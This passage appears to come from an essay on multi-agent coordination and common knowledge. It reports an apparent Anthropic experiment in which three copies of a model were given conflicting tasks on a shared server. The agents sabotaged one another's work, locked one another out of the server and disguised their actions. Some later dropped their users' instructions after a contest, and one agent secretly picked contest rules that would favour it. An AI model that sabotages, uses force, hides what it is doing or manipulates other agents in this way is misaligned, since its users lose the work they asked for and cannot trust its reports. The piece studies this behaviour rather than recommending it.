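An operator can provide most of the missing knowledge. Suppose the operator gives two agents the same prompt and truthfully tells them in it that both run the same model and have received exactly this prompt. Whenever this is true, each agent knows it, so by Halpern and Moses's induction rule it is common knowledge. If the model always responds to this prompt in the same way, the option both will choose is also common knowledge, in the external sense. If the model's responses vary, the agents have at best common p-belief about the choice. An operator who can write such a prompt could usually just tell both agents which option to choose.

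### Three agents on one server

In the last experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model tasks that they couldn't all complete. Each had to rewrite the same program on a shared server in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, with 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

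All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the server and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Truce | All three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
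| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes, and Sonnet 5 came second. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually ended within two hours, with or without a truce.

In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent won by force and then restored the others' access before they agreed on a truce, so the model's figure doesn't mean that its agents behaved peacefully. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force sooner.

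An agent whose changes keep disappearing can't tell at first whether the cause is a fault, an attacker or another agent doing its job. To get from there to a truce that it can rely on, it has to learn roughly the following:

1. Another agent is undoing its changes.
2. That agent is following instructions and isn't hostile.
3. The instructions conflict, so they can't all succeed.
4. The others have understood this too, and will stop if it stops.

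In many of the successful episodes, the agents left messages or files on the server explaining their tasks, apologising and proposing a truce. They then removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. A note explaining an agent's task can supply the second and third points. The fourth needs replies, because an agent that stops alone may lose its work, like a player who hunts the stag alone.

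The second point should have been easy for copies of the same model. Each agent took the others' behaviour as hostile while behaving in much the same way itself. If it had known the others were copies, it could have asked what would make it keep changing the program back itself. The likely answer was an instruction to do so.

It isn't clear how much of the conflict came from ignorance, because Anthropic had no comparison group in which the agents knew about one another from the start. Telling them would probably have prevented the early misunderstandings, and a list on the server of every agent's current task would be an easy way to do it. But the tasks would still have conflicted. If the agents had common knowledge of the conflict, they would have a reason to stop and ask, but they still wouldn't know whose instructions should prevail.

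Some Mythos 5 agents answered that question by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The losers gave up their users' instructions and let the winner take over. In one episode, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents could see the rules it proposed, but not its reason for proposing them.
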